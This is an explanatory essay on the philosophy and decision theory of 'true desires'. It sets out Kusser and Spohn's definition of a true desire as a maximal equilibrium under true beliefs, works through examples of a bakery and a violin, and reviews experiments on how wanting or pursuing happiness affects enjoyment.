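# Defining a person's true desires by equilibrium, true beliefs and idealised reflection

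## Desires, beliefs and satisfaction: the background

A person's true desires are, roughly, the desires she would have if she were not mistaken about what the things she wants would do for her. Philosophers use the idea to explain how someone can get what she wanted and find that it does not satisfy her.

Suppose Ruth, who works in an insurance office, has wanted to run a bakery for ten years. She saves up and opens one. It does well and is just as she pictured it, but a year later it brings her neither enjoyment nor contentment. A friend tells her that she never really wanted it.

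Taken literally, the friend's claim is false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to want something is to be disposed to do whatever you believe is likely to bring it about, and Ruth did those things for ten years. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes wanting something in a merely behavioural sense from being genuinely attracted to it. Ruth was genuinely attracted too, as she even read about ovens in bed. So if the friend has a point, "really" must mean something other than "in fact".

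*The Utility of Pleasure is a Pain for Decision Theory* (Kusser and Spohn, 1992) gives the most exact account of what it might mean. The account uses a few terms from decision theory, the formal theory of how a person's beliefs and desires together make some choices rational.

### Intrinsic desires, extrinsic desires and utility

An intrinsic desire is a desire for something for its own sake, as when someone with a headache wants it gone. An extrinsic desire is a desire for something because of what one expects it to lead to. Someone who wants a hammer, for example, usually wants it because she has a picture to hang and believes that a hammer will help. A person can want the same thing in both ways. Kusser and Spohn point out that money buys a comfortable life, but some people also want it for its own sake.

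Extrinsic desires change as beliefs change. In an exercise in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a person wants an invitation to a party, stops wanting one when she hears that Bob will be there, and wants one again when she hears about the free beer. Her intrinsic desires may have stayed the same throughout.

Utility is a number for how strongly a person wants something to be the case. It does not measure pleasure. The word can cause confusion because Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, the founders of modern utilitarianism, did not properly distinguish the two. A soldier can choose a painful death to save her comrades because she gives their survival a high utility, even though she does not expect to enjoy anything. Total utility includes all of a person's reasons for wanting something, whether they come from appetite, conscience, love or fear.

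Beliefs can also be expressed as numbers. A subjective probability is a person's degree of confidence that something is or will be true, from 0 (certainly not) to 1 (certainly). The objective probability of an event is its actual probability, whatever anyone believes.

These numbers combine into an expected utility, which is an average of the utilities of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. Suppose Ruth, still at the insurance office, is choosing between a week on the coast and a week in a city, and gives the four possible weeks these utilities:

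| | Sun | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Coast | 10 | 0 |
| City | 6 | 5 |

She thinks the chance of sun is 0.7 in either place. Then:

- Coast: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7
- City: 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 5 = 5.7

These utilities are extrinsic, since they reflect only what she expects each trip to lead to. If she also likes going to the coast for its own sake, whatever the weather, with a utility of 1, the coast's total utility is 1 + 7 = 8, and she should book that trip.

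Written generally, for an option A that may or may not lead to a result B, the extrinsic utility of A is

P(B | A) × U(B) + P(not-B | A) × U(not-B),

where U stands for total utility and P(B | A) is the probability of B if A happens. Where B matters partly for what it leads to in turn, the same calculation first supplies a number for B. Deliberation thus runs backwards along the chain of causes, from the things a person wants for themselves to the acts open to her now.

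Suppose that Ruth has misread the forecast and the objective probability of sun is only 0.4. The coast drops to 1 + 4 = 5, below the city at 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 5 = 5.4. In a modest sense, Ruth did not truly want to go to the coast more than to the city, because her preference rested on a false belief and she would have lost it if somebody had corrected that belief.

That explanation works for holidays because Ruth's desire doesn't affect how the holiday turns out. Wanting the coast more does not make the weather sunnier, and the example assumes that it does not change what a sunny week is worth to her. A bakery may well be different, since how much Ruth enjoys running one could depend on how much she wants to.

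Another limit is that correcting beliefs in this way can change only extrinsic desires. David Hume held that no evidence or argument bears on a person's basic desires. On his view, someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have a finger scratched has made no mistake in reasoning. The preference is not a mistake under standard decision theory either. If Ruth wanted the bakery for its own sake, the theory would give no grounds for calling her desire mistaken, however flat she feels behind the counter.

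### Having a desire fulfilled and being satisfied

A desire is fulfilled when the thing wanted comes about, whether or not the person knows it. Satisfaction, as used here, is an inner state, such as enjoyment or contentment, that a person wants for its own sake. The two are easy to confuse because English uses "satisfied" for both.

A desire's fulfilment and the feeling of satisfaction can each occur without the other. Gosling (1969), in *Pleasure and desire*, describes an ailing parent who gives up pleasures and saves so that the children will have a good start in life after the parent's death. If the children get it, the desire is fulfilled, but the parent is no longer alive to feel satisfied. Conversely, a man who wants his work to be the wonder of the age may feel satisfied because he falsely believes that it is. Russell remarks in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921) that believing in such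 things is a much easier way to get a considerable portion of the satisfaction they would bring.

Some philosophers have nonetheless tried to define satisfaction or happiness as the fulfilment of desires. Kusser and Spohn see this tendency in Immanuel Kant and John Rawls. Kant described happiness as the state of a rational being for whom everything goes according to wish and will. For Rawls, people are happy when their rational plans are going well and they have good reason to expect this to continue. Kusser and Spohn object that people have too often got what they wanted without being satisfied, and that enjoyment has a vivid character of its own that no definition in terms of fulfilment captures.

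A condition about timing would not fully save the definition. *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* contains a proposal to count a desire as satisfied only if the person gets something while they want it. This would deal with Ruth's case if she no longer wanted a bakery by opening day, but not if she still wanted the shop on the morning she unlocked it and felt nothing much.

Kusser and Spohn also reject the opposite reduction, which treats the strength of a want as just the amount of satisfaction the person expects. On that view, an agent has beliefs about her future pleasures but no wants. They regard this as an obvious distortion, and the example of the ailing parent supports them, since the parent wants something very much and expects no pleasure from it.

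People confuse the fulfilment of a desire with satisfaction partly because fulfilment usually does satisfy. They also do so because, from a person's own point of view, wanting something and expecting satisfaction from it go together, which bears directly on what a true desire could be. If she wants something while believing that it will not satisfy her, she either has some other reason for wanting it, perhaps a moral one, or is being foolish. Kusser and Spohn compare this with G. E. Moore's paradox about belief. Nobody can sensibly say "It is raining, but I don't believe it", because each of us has to take her own beliefs to be true. Those beliefs can still be false, as other people may know and she may later learn. In the same way, Ruth had to suppose that the bakery would satisfy her, and she was wrong.

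### The idea that a genuine desire is one that satisfies

Kusser and Spohn share the older view that our genuine desires are those whose fulfilment satisfies us. In a footnote, they name Bertrand Russell, J. C. B. Gosling and Ernst Tugendhat among its supporters, though the support is looser than one might expect.

Russell starts with hungry animals. Discomfort sets an animal moving, and it keeps moving until something ends the discomfort. Whatever normally ends it is the purpose of the behaviour and is what the animal desires. People, unlike animals, also have beliefs about what they desire, and these can be false because only experience shows what ends a discomfort. Russell's example is a man whose lover has jilted him. He wants revenge, but he is too vain to admit how badly he is hurt and too civilised to think himself vengeful. He grows restless and decides that he wants to travel round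 the world. The East disappoints him until he hears that someone has jilted her in turn, and then he finds the tropical islands delightful.

This is very close to the friend's remark to Ruth. Russell still accepts that the man wanted to travel. He says that believing one wants a thing tends to produce a real want for it, and this "secondary" desire sent the man round the world. But fulfilling it could not satisfy him thoroughly.

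Ludwig Wittgenstein objected that if he wanted an apple and someone punched him in the stomach, taking away his appetite, Russell's theory would imply that he had wanted the punch all along. This objection applies to any test that looks only for the end of restlessness. It does not apply to Kusser and Spohn's account, in which satisfaction is a state that the person herself wants, not just the absence of restlessness.

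According to Roughley's *Wanting and Affect*, Gosling makes a more cautious claim. He distinguishes a kind of wanting "with pleasure connotations" and observes that people who largely lacked it would be unlike most human beings. This does not imply that satisfying a genuine desire must always bring pleasure, and the example of the ailing parent suggests that sometimes it does not.

Roughley doubts that talk of "really wanting" is literally true. People say "you didn't really want it" both to someone who gets no pleasure from a thing and to someone who won't take the steps needed to get it. Both desires were real. The disappointed person did want the thing, as her efforts to get it show, and the idle person wants it too weakly to act. Some people even go on wanting what they know will harm them.

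Tugendhat (2018) approaches the question through the history of ethics in *Antická a moderní etika*, the Czech translation of a lecture he gave in Heidelberg in 1980. The question in ancient ethics was what I really want for myself, while in modern ethics it is what I must do with regard to others. He thinks the ancient question still needs an answer. He sets aside mistakes about means, like Ruth's about the weather, and asks what it could mean to be mistaken about one's ends.

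The passage nearest to Kusser and Spohn's idea is Tugendhat's restatement of Kant. On this view, no description of a proper human life can determine what would truly fulfil a person's will. She can discover this only through the feeling that comes with fulfilment. But Kant thought that feelings yield no generally valid rules for becoming happy, so Tugendhat looks for a criterion that would answer this worry. He wants something like physical health, which it would be irrational not to want, and finds it in the psychoanalyst Lawrence Kubie's account of neurosis. Kubie describes neurotic behaviour as compulsive, meaning that it repeats automatically, whatever the situation, its use or its consequences. Tugendhat concludes that a person truly wants what she chooses freely. The adverb "truly" describes how she wants something rather than a special class of objects.

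Tugendhat's view therefore differs from the one under discussion. If Ruth chose the bakery freely, then by his criterion she truly wanted it, and her later flatness does not count against that.

### Kusser and Spohn's definition

The comparison with belief shows how to answer Roughley. A desire that is not true is still a desire, just as a false belief is still a belief. Ruth really did want the bakery, as people really did believe the sun went round the earth. Kusser and Spohn add that a rational person must look for true desires and true beliefs but need not have them.

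On this definition, a true desire is one in maximal equilibrium given true beliefs or objective probabilities. A desire is in equilibrium when its strength equals the value that the person expects from its object, supposing that she wants it that much. If several strengths pass this test, the maximal equilibrium is the one with the highest utility. The supposition addresses a circularity, since how much to want a thing depends on how satisfying it will be, which depends on how much one wants it. The definition shares its appeal to true beliefs with full-information accounts, which ask what a person would want if she were fully informed.

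Kusser and Spohn assume that people want their own satisfaction for its own sake, but the definition does not require that they want nothing else. The ailing parent's desire is therefore not defective merely because the parent will not be there to enjoy the result.

A true desire in this sense differs from an authentic one. Many writers on autonomy call a desire authentic if the person endorses it, an idea they owe largely to Harry Frankfurt's "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971). Frankfurt contrasted an addict who hates his craving with one who is glad of it. The glad addict endorses his desire whether or not the drug still satisfies him. Ruth, too, fully endorsed her wish for a bakery. Conversely, a man may be ashamed of wanting a quiet life that would suit him well.

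Applying the definition to a desire like Ruth's takes six steps, in this order:

1. Check for the circle. If wanting the bakery more or less would make no difference to how satisfying it is, the calculation used for the holidays will do.
2. Set up the equilibrium condition and find the strengths of desire that meet it.
3. Correct the beliefs that went into the condition, putting objective probabilities in place of Ruth's own, and solve it again.
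4. Choose the equilibrium with the highest utility, if there is more than one.
5. Repeat the procedure when the causes of her satisfaction change.
6. Decide what to pursue, so far as the result can guide her.

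## Checking whether wanting something changes how satisfying it is

The first step is to check whether wanting the bakery more would change how much Ruth enjoys it, since this can create the circle. The idea that wanting something can affect how much we enjoy it is nearly three hundred years old.

### Butler's argument

In 1729 Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, argued against people who explained all human conduct by self-love, the desire for one's own happiness. He pointed out that without an appetite for food, nobody would get more pleasure from eating it than from swallowing a stone. He thought happiness in general comes from getting particular things we already want. Without those desires, he wrote, "you leave self-love absolutely nothing at all to employ itself about" except avoiding pain.

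Many philosophers think this refutes psychological hedonism, the view that people want nothing for its own sake except their own pleasure. In *Butler's Stone*, Tilley (2018) defends the philosopher Elliott Sober's objection that it does not. If Butler is right that Ruth can enjoy a bakery only if she first wants one, her enjoyment comes after her desire. But hedonists claim only that an expectation of enjoyment comes before the desire, and that could still be true. Perhaps Ruth began to want a bakery because a cousin who ran one told her how much fun it was.

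The Scottish judge Lord Kames tried to close this gap later in the eighteenth century. He held that nobody has any prospect of pleasure from a thing until they want it. Tilley replies that people can have good grounds for expecting pleasure from something they don't yet want. For example, someone they trust may have told them they would enjoy it, or it may resemble things they have enjoyed before.

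Butler's argument is little more effective against the cruder view that every desire is a desire for pleasure. Someone who holds that view will take "an appetite for food" to mean an appetite for the pleasure of eating, and will disagree with nothing in the argument.

Tilley thinks the argument still has value because it undermines a common reason for believing in hedonism. People notice that getting what they want usually pleases them, and they conclude that pleasure was probably what they wanted all along. But if Butler is right, we often feel pleasure because we got something we wanted, whatever made us want it.

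All this depends on Butler's premise that some pleasures come only from getting what we already wanted. Tilley finds the premise plausible but does not defend it. Tilley also limits it to some pleasures, since a cool breeze can please someone who wasn't hoping for one.

Kusser and Spohn present their argument as a modern version of Butler's. It requires a premise close to his, but it doesn't require his conclusion. If how much we enjoy some things depends on how much we want them, then decision theory has a problem whether or not hedonism is true.

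### Why the ordinary calculation usually works

The ordinary calculation, which Ruth used for her holidays, also works over several steps, each using only numbers she already has. Suppose she wants a bakery only because she expects it to make her content. Contentment has a utility of 10 for her, and its absence 0. If a bakery has a 0.6 chance of making her content, its utility is 0.6 × 10 = 6. If signing a lease gives her a 0.9 chance of getting the bakery, and otherwise leads to nothing, signing has a utility of 0.9 × 6 = 5.4.

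Ruth's desires do affect the world, of course. She signs the lease because she wants to. This creates no circle, because the desire affects the result only through the act. Once she has signed, the strength of her wish to sign makes no further difference to whether she gets the keys. The act "screens off" the desire from its result. In symbols,

P(B | A and U(A) = x) is the same for every x,

where U(A) = x means that the person wants A with strength x. The same must hold if A does not happen. When both conditions hold, she can ignore x and simply use P(B | A).

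Kusser and Spohn argue that decision theory has always relied on this assumption without stating it. Nobody noticed because most applications deal with money, weather and other things outside the person, which our desires affect only through what we choose to do. They admit "only" is a slight exaggeration, since desires also show in behaviour we don't intend. If Ruth's face lights up when she sees the shop, for example, the landlord may ask for more rent.

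### Why it fails for satisfaction

Satisfaction is a state of the person who has the desire, so the desire can affect it without the person doing anything. Kusser and Spohn give the example of two men watching Super Bowl XXII, an American football final, on television, where neither can influence the game. When the Denver Broncos score the first touchdown, one man exults because he wants the Broncos to win, and the other gets nervous because he wants the Redskins to win.

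In another of their examples, a woman became pregnant two years ago and was miserable. Now she is pregnant again and very happy, because this time she wants a baby. Her desire contributes to her happiness partly by leading her to stop using a contraceptive and so become pregnant, and the ordinary calculation can handle that part. But her desire also affects how she feels about being pregnant, and no act screens off that effect. Even if we hold the pregnancy fixed, her happiness still depends on how much she wanted it.

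Now suppose the same is true of Ruth, so that a bakery is more likely to make her content the more she wants it:

| How much she wants the bakery | Chance that it makes her content | Utility the calculation gives |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 |

To find out how much to want the bakery, Ruth needs to know how likely it is to make her content. But to know that, she needs to know how much she wants it, which is what she was trying to find out.

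She might try to get round this by averaging. If she thinks she is equally likely to want the bakery with strength 4 or 6, the average chance of contentment is 0.5, and the bakery's utility comes out at 5. But then she knows that she should want it with strength 5, which contradicts her assumption that the strength is either 4 or 6. Kusser and Spohn call this self-defeating. A starting number is safe only if the calculation gives the same number back, and there may be more than one such number.

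In their example of choosing a profession, you can't decide between medicine and carpentry just by asking which would satisfy you more. How satisfying each would be for you isn't definite until you have at least a rough idea of how much you want to be a doctor or a carpenter, and learning more about hospitals wouldn't change that.

Tilley's reply to Kames is a useful caution here. People can expect to enjoy a profession before they want it, sometimes with good reason. But if their enjoyment will depend on how much they want it, their forecast includes a guess about how much they will come to want it. Despite this circularity, Ruth can predict that she will like running a bakery, but she can't treat her prediction as a fact about bakeries that she could have looked up before she had any feelings about them.

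Wanting a thing more doesn't always make it more satisfying. Kusser and Spohn note that someone may pursue an aim so grimly that she can't enjoy reaching it. A person who has long gone without something may find no amount of it enough, or may be grateful for a little. Some things satisfy us only if we weren't trying to get them. The circle arises whenever the strength of a desire affects how satisfying its object is, as it does in all these cases.

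### Attempts to deny the circle

Kusser and Spohn consider several ways of denying that the circle exists. One is to blame their version of decision theory and look for another. They reply that causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by what they would bring about, has the same roots as the version they use. They doubt that evidential decision theory, which evaluates acts by what they are evidence for, would do better, and they leave it to their opponents to show that it would. They rule out giving a utility to each combination, such as having a bakery and being content, instead of adding intrinsic and extrinsic utility. We would still have to weight the combinations by the chance of contentment, and that chance is what causes the problem. This makes it likely that other versions have the same problem, but it doesn't prove it.

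Their reply to the suggestion that only hedonists need worry is much stronger. The circle arises for anyone who wants some inner state for its own sake. Nearly everyone wants to be content and free of pain, including people who also care about justice or their children. It would not help to stop deriving the utility of bakeries from the utility of contentment, because the two are obviously connected and a theory of rational desire should explain how.

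A more technical objection is that it is unclear which of Ruth's desires is supposed to affect her contentment. If it is her intrinsic desire for a bakery, there is no circle, because she has that desire before she calculates anything. If it is her extrinsic desire, Kusser and Spohn seem to contradict themselves, since they say that the circle prevents anyone from deriving an extrinsic utility. Total utility seems to have the same problem, because it is the sum of intrinsic and extrinsic utility.

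They answer that total utility needn't equal that sum. That equality is an assumption of the ordinary calculation, and the circularity is a reason to drop it. The pregnant woman's happiness depends on how much she wants a baby overall, which includes wanting the baby for its own sake, wanting to please her husband or parents, worrying about the costs and looking forward to the happiness itself. Someone may also want a profession only for the satisfaction and the salary, with no intrinsic desire for it.

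This reply works for professions and babies, but less clearly for football. If a fan wants his team to win purely for its own sake, and only that desire affects how he feels about a touchdown, then we can know the strength of the desire in advance and there is no circle. The example of the two men watching television shows that a desire can affect satisfaction directly, but a circle also requires the desire to depend on the satisfaction, which the example doesn't show.

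The circle would remain even if, as some people would rather say, utility and satisfaction were the same thing, and wanting the bakery were just expecting satisfaction from it. In Kusser and Spohn's examples, the satisfaction a person expects would then affect the satisfaction she gets, so Ruth would have to know how much she does expect before she could work out how much she should expect. Equating satisfaction with getting what one wants would remove the circle, but it would also make Ruth's disappointment impossible.

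Kusser and Spohn say that people often enjoy things because they want them. They argue that this is compatible with what someone may well say when asked why she wants a thing, which is that she enjoys it, because the word "because" has two meanings here. Ruth enjoys the bakery partly as an effect of wanting it, and one of her reasons for wanting it is that she will enjoy it. The most tempting objection to their view is that the two claims conflict, and they admit that it once misled them too.

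If believing that she will enjoy the bakery makes Ruth want it, and wanting it makes her enjoy it, then her belief helps to make itself true. Kusser and Spohn deal with this problem by distinguishing her belief that the bakery will satisfy her from her belief that it will satisfy her given that she wants it as she does. The second is an ordinary belief about cause and effect, which experience can support or refute, and they argue that only this one remains once she understands her situation. It gives her a reason to keep her desire, but she didn't derive the desire from it. Their reply succeeds, but only because they accept a kind of reason for wanting things that standard decision theory leaves out.

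### Experiments on wanting and enjoyment

Everyday examples are limited as evidence about causes. The woman may have been short of money two years ago, which could explain both why she didn't want a baby and why she was miserable. Experiments can avoid this problem by changing how much people want something and measuring how much they enjoy it. However, most of the relevant experiments change how much people want to be happy, rather than how much they want a particular thing.

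In *The pursuit and assessment of happiness can be self-defeating* (2003), Schooler, Ariely and Loewenstein had people listen to Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring*. They told some listeners to try to feel as happy as possible, some to keep track of how happy they were, some to do both, and the rest just to listen. Trying to be happy lowered people's reported mood, and keeping track lowered their ratings of their own happiness. The researchers called these results preliminary.

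They also asked 475 people about their plans for New Year's Eve 1999 and later asked how it had gone. On a ten-point scale, people who had planned a big party enjoyed the night 2.43 points less than they had expected. The gap was 1.57 points for those who had planned a small celebration and 0.9 for those who had planned none. But a night can fall further short of high hopes than of low ones, so we can learn little from this about whether the hopes themselves made the night less enjoyable.

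Yuna Ferguson and Kennon Sheldon suspected that the choice of Stravinsky had caused the music result. In *Trying to be happier really can work* (2013), they had 167 people listen for twelve minutes either to *The Rite of Spring* or to a cheerful part of Aaron Copland's *Rodeo*. They told half to concentrate on improving their mood and the other half not to try. People who heard Copland and tried to cheer up reported the best mood, while trying did not help those who heard Stravinsky. In a second experiment, 68 people came to a laboratory five times over two weeks to hear music they had picked from a list. Happiness rose among those who tried to become happier but not among those who only attended to the music.

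Jarrett (2013), in *Can you will yourself happier?*, points out that the first of these experiments did not measure changes in mood. In the second, the people who were not trying to be happier started out slightly happier, so they may have had less room to improve. Even so, the results make it hard to believe that trying to be happy always backfires.

Mauss, Tamir and colleagues (2011), in *Can Seeking Happiness Make People Happy?*, changed how much people valued happiness without telling them to do anything about it. They gave some of their 69 participants, all women, a fake newspaper article saying that happy people are more successful, healthy and popular. The others read the same text with "making accurate judgments" in place of happiness. In a separate trial with 40 people, the happiness article had raised the average score on a seven-point scale of valuing happiness from 4.0 to 4.6.

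Each woman then watched a two-minute film, either of a figure skater winning a gold medal and celebrating with her coach or of a happily married man losing his wife. Among those who saw the skater, the women who had read about happiness reported a worse balance of positive and negative feelings than the others. They were also more disappointed in how they felt (3.1 against 1.7 on a nine-point scale). The article made no significant difference to women who saw the sad film.

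Mauss and colleagues suggest that people who value happiness highly set themselves a high standard and feel disappointed when they miss it. During a sad film, they can blame the film for their mood. The women who read about happiness tried harder to feel good during both films but felt worse only during the happy one, so trying harder doesn't seem enough to explain why they felt worse. Only 35 women watched the happy film, so the result needs some caution.

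The same researchers surveyed 59 women and found that those who valued happiness more had lower well-being, but only if their lives had recently been fairly free of stress. Later studies had mixed results. *Valuing Happiness is Not a Good Way of Pursuing Happiness* found a similar pattern outside North America. *Psychological inflexibility and valuing happiness* found that, among Spanish women, valuing happiness was linked to only one of three measures of well-being, how often they had negative feelings.

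*Unpacking the Pursuit of Happiness* (Zerwas, Ford and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for the disagreement. Using data from 1,815 people, the researchers separated aspiring to happiness (treating it as an important goal) from being concerned about it (judging how happy one is). Only concern was associated with lower well-being. People who were concerned about their happiness tended to feel worse about their own emotions during pleasant events, which partly accounted for the link. These findings are correlational, but they fit the skater experiment well.

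How much a person wants to be happy, and how she goes about it, can therefore make her more or less happy. This gives some support to Kusser and Spohn, but Ruth wants a bakery, and as Butler insisted, wanting a particular thing is different from wanting to be happy.

*Lusting while loathing* (2010) comes closer, because it is about wanting an object. People who had failed to win a prize were willing to pay more for it than people who had won it, but were more likely to trade it away when they did get it. They wanted it more and liked it less, but losing may have caused both changes, so the result doesn't show that wanting it more made them like it less. A conclusive test would strengthen some people's desire for an object without frustrating them, give the object to everyone, and compare how much they enjoyed it. None of these experiments does that, so the best evidence for the circle still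 comes from everyday life.

### Telling circular cases from ordinary ones

Not every desire that involves satisfaction is circular. Kusser and Spohn mention some exceptions but give no test for them. Their examples suggest four questions.

1. Does the person want the thing at least partly for the satisfaction it will bring? The ailing parent who saves for the children does not, so the ordinary calculation will do. It will also do if moral reasons settle the matter whatever the satisfaction.
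2. If she got exactly the same thing and did exactly the same work for it, but had wanted it less, would it satisfy her more or less than it does? Kusser and Spohn imagine ordering an exotic dish and not much liking it. If the desire for the dish makes no difference to its taste, the diner can simply lower her estimate of the dish and order something else next time.
3. Does the desire that makes this difference depend in turn on how much satisfaction she expects? If she wants the thing purely for its own sake, like the football fan, she can put the strength of that desire into the calculation as a fixed number.
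4. Is the difference big enough to matter? If wanting the bakery more changed its utility only from 6.0 to 6.1, Ruth could ignore it.

The second question is the hardest to answer, because people rarely get the same thing twice while wanting it to different degrees. Ruth could compare bakers who always wanted a shop with bakers who inherited one, but the two groups will differ in other ways too. Suppose she finds that, given the same ovens and takings, people who wanted to be bakers are much happier. She wants a bakery largely because she expects it to make her content, so its utility is 3 or 7 depending on how much she wants it. If staying at the insurance office has a utility of 5, she can't use the ordinary calculation to decide which of the two to prefer.

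## Writing down and solving the equilibrium condition

Both times Ruth tried a number for how much she wanted the bakery, the calculation returned a different number. To find an equilibrium, Kusser and Spohn write an equation whose solutions are the strengths of desire at which the two numbers are equal.

### The equation

Suppose Mara is wondering how much to want to take up the violin. Let A be her taking it up and B the satisfaction she may get from it. If her chance of enjoying the violin depends on how much she wants to play it, the ordinary calculation, which uses P(B | A), won't work.

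Kusser and Spohn replace P(B | A) with P(B | A and U(A) = x), which is the chance that she will be satisfied if she takes up the violin and wants to do so with strength x. Now suppose she does want it with strength x. The calculation then gives some number y, which is what the violin is worth to a person who wants it that much. So if she wants it with strength x, she should want it with strength y, and she can manage both only if x and y are the same number. This gives their equation (3):

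x = I(A) + P(B | A and U(A) = x) × U(B) + P(not-B | A and U(A) = x) × U(not-B).

The symbols mean the following:

- x is the strength with which Mara wants to take up the violin, all her reasons included. It is the unknown, and it stands on both sides because of the circle.
- I(A) is how much she wants to take up the violin for its own sake, leaving aside any satisfaction. It can be negative.
- U(B) and U(not-B) are the utilities of being satisfied and of not being satisfied. Since people want satisfaction for its own sake, U(B) is usually just its intrinsic utility.
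- The two probabilities are her chances of being satisfied and of not being satisfied, given that she takes up the violin and wants it with strength x. They add up to 1. For now they are Mara's own estimates, which may be wrong.

Say that satisfaction is worth 10 to Mara and its absence 0. She dislikes the effort of practising, so I(A) is −1. If we write p(x) for her chance of being satisfied when she wants the violin with strength x, the equation shrinks to

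x = −1 + 10p(x).

This equation counts Mara as either satisfied or not. If she might be delighted, mildly pleased or bored, we can easily include one term for each. The equation also subtracts the same amount for effort whether or not she enjoys herself. If practising bothered her only when she wasn't enjoying herself, the equation would be x = 10p(x) − (1 − p(x)), or x = −1 + 11p(x), and she would face the same kind of problem with slightly different numbers.

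Kusser and Spohn deny that the term 10p(x) is the extrinsic utility of the violin, although it looks like it. Their reason is that Mara can't calculate the term until she knows x.

### One equilibrium or two

How many answers the equation has depends on how p(x) varies with x. Suppose that wanting the violin helps Mara to enjoy it, but only gently:

p(x) = 0.3 + 0.04x.

If she is indifferent to the violin, she has a 0.3 chance of enjoying it, and each extra unit of desire adds 0.04 to that chance. The strength of her desire, x, must then satisfy x = −1 + 3 + 0.4x, so 0.6x = 2 and the only solution is x = 3.33, approximately. To check, a desire of strength 3.33 gives her a chance of about 0.433 of enjoying the violin, and −1 + 4.33 is 3.33.

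Mara could also find this number by trial and error. If she starts with no desire for the violin, she works out that it is worth 2 to her. But if she wants it with strength 2, it is worth 2.8, and repeating the calculation gives 3.12, then about 3.25, and so on towards 3.33. If she starts by wanting it far too much, with strength 9, the values fall through 5.6 and 4.24 towards the same number, so the circularity doesn't prevent her from reaching an answer here.

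Now suppose that Mara's chance of satisfaction depends on a threshold. It is 0.2 if her desire to play the violin has a strength below 3, and 0.8 if the strength is 3 or more. This might be because a learner who only mildly wants to play takes every squeak as proof that she is wasting her time, while one who badly wants to play, after the same amount of practice, takes it as a stage she has to go through.

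- Below 3, the violin is worth −1 + 10 × 0.2 = 1. Since 1 is below 3, this is an equilibrium.
- From 3 up, it is worth −1 + 10 × 0.8 = 7. Since 7 is above 3, this is an equilibrium too.

Both a half-hearted and a keen Mara are therefore right to want the violin as much as they do, and neither is mistaken about it or about herself. Strengths of 2 or 5 would be mistakes, since the violin is worth 1 to someone who wants it with strength 2 and 7 to someone who wants it with strength 5. Kusser and Spohn expect that more than one solution will be quite common, so their definition of a true desire specifies the maximal equilibrium, which is 7 here.

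### When no strength of desire will do

Wanting something too much can also spoil it. Suppose Mara plays happily unless she cares greatly, in which case she gets so anxious about each note that she rarely enjoys playing. Her chance of satisfaction is 0.8 if she wants the violin with a strength below 3, and 0.2 if the strength is 3 or more.

If the strength of Mara's desire to play is below 3, the violin is worth 7, so she ought to want to play more than she does. If the strength is 3 or more, the violin is worth 1, so she ought to want to play less. No strength therefore satisfies the equilibrium condition.

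In game theory, players who have no stable choice can often get one by choosing at random. Uncertainty about her own desire would not help Mara this way, because averaging over its possible strengths is self-defeating, as it was for Ruth.

Kusser and Spohn remark only that a case with no solution "is too bad", and that suitable assumptions about continuity may rule such cases out. To say that p is continuous means that it never jumps, so that a small enough change in how much Mara wants the violin makes only a small change in her chance of enjoying it. It is easy to see why this guarantees a solution:

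1. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so −1 + 10p(x) always lies between −1 and 9.
2. If Mara's desire has strength −1, meaning that she would rather avoid the violin, then the violin is worth at least as much to her as she wants it.
3. If her desire has strength 9, the violin is worth at most as much to her as she wants it.
4. As the strength rises from −1 to 9, the violin's worth therefore starts at or above the strength of the desire and ends at or below it. If neither jumps, they must be equal somewhere on the way.

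For the anxious player, the violin's worth drops from 7 to 1 exactly where it would have had to pass through 3. But a solution can exist without continuity, since the threshold that gave Mara two equilibria was also a jump.

The argument above covers one desire at a time. If Mara's pleasure in the violin also depended on how much she wanted to paint, and her pleasure in painting on how much she wanted to play, she would need two strengths of desire that fitted together. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the argument to several desires at once, again assuming continuity. Economists use theorems of this kind to prove that a set of prices exists at which every market clears. Kusser and Spohn think they could presumably use such theorems too, but they don't work out the mathematics because they doubt that anyone could deliberate with the equation.

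Continuity is a fairly mild assumption if desires come in every strength, since nobody's pleasure collapses when her desire rises from 2.999 to 3. But perhaps people want things only in rough grades, such as slightly, quite a lot and desperately. Then a desire can't pass through every value as it grows, and a mathematical solution may lie between two grades.

### An equilibrium that repeated adjustment never reaches

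We can remove the jump from the anxious player's case by letting her pleasure fade as her desire grows. Say her chance of satisfaction is 0.8 up to x = 2, falls evenly to 0.2 at x = 4, and stays there. Between 2 and 4 this is p(x) = 1.4 − 0.3x, so x = −1 + 14 − 3x, and x = 3.25. As continuity requires, there is now an equilibrium. (If Mara could want things only with whole-number strengths, there would still be none.)

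Suppose she doesn't know the answer and tries to find it as she did before, by working out what the violin is worth to her and adjusting her desire to match. She starts close, at 3:

| How much she wants the violin | Chance that it satisfies her | What it is worth to her |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 7 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 1 |

She then alternates between 1 and 7 forever. Even if she starts at 3.26, close to the equilibrium, she goes to 3.22, 3.34, 2.98 and 4.06, and then alternates between 1 and 7 as before.

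This happens because, near the equilibrium, one extra unit of desire lowers the violin's worth by three units, so each correction overshoots and leaves an error three times as large on the other side. In the earlier case, where wanting the violin raised its worth only slightly, one extra unit of desire added 0.4 units of worth, so each correction left an error only 0.4 times as large. In general, repeated full corrections approach an equilibrium if one extra unit of desire changes the object's worth by less than one unit, and move away from it if the change is more than one unit.

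If Mara moved only a quarter of the way towards each new number, she would go from 3 to the equilibrium at 3.25 in one step and stay there. If she moved halfway, she would alternate between 3 and 3.5 indefinitely. So whether she reaches the equilibrium depends on how far she moves at each step, which equation (3) does not specify.

Adjusting in smaller steps doesn't always help either. If we smooth the threshold case in the same way, so that her chance of satisfaction rises evenly from 0.2 at x = 2 to 0.8 at x = 4, the equilibria at 1 and 7 remain and a third appears at 2.5. From 2.6 she would move to 2.8, 3.4, 5.2 and then 7, and from 2.4 she would move to 2.2, 1.6 and then 1. Smaller steps would only make her move away from 2.5 more slowly. She could be in equilibrium at 2.5 if she started there, but adjusting would never bring her there from anywhere else.

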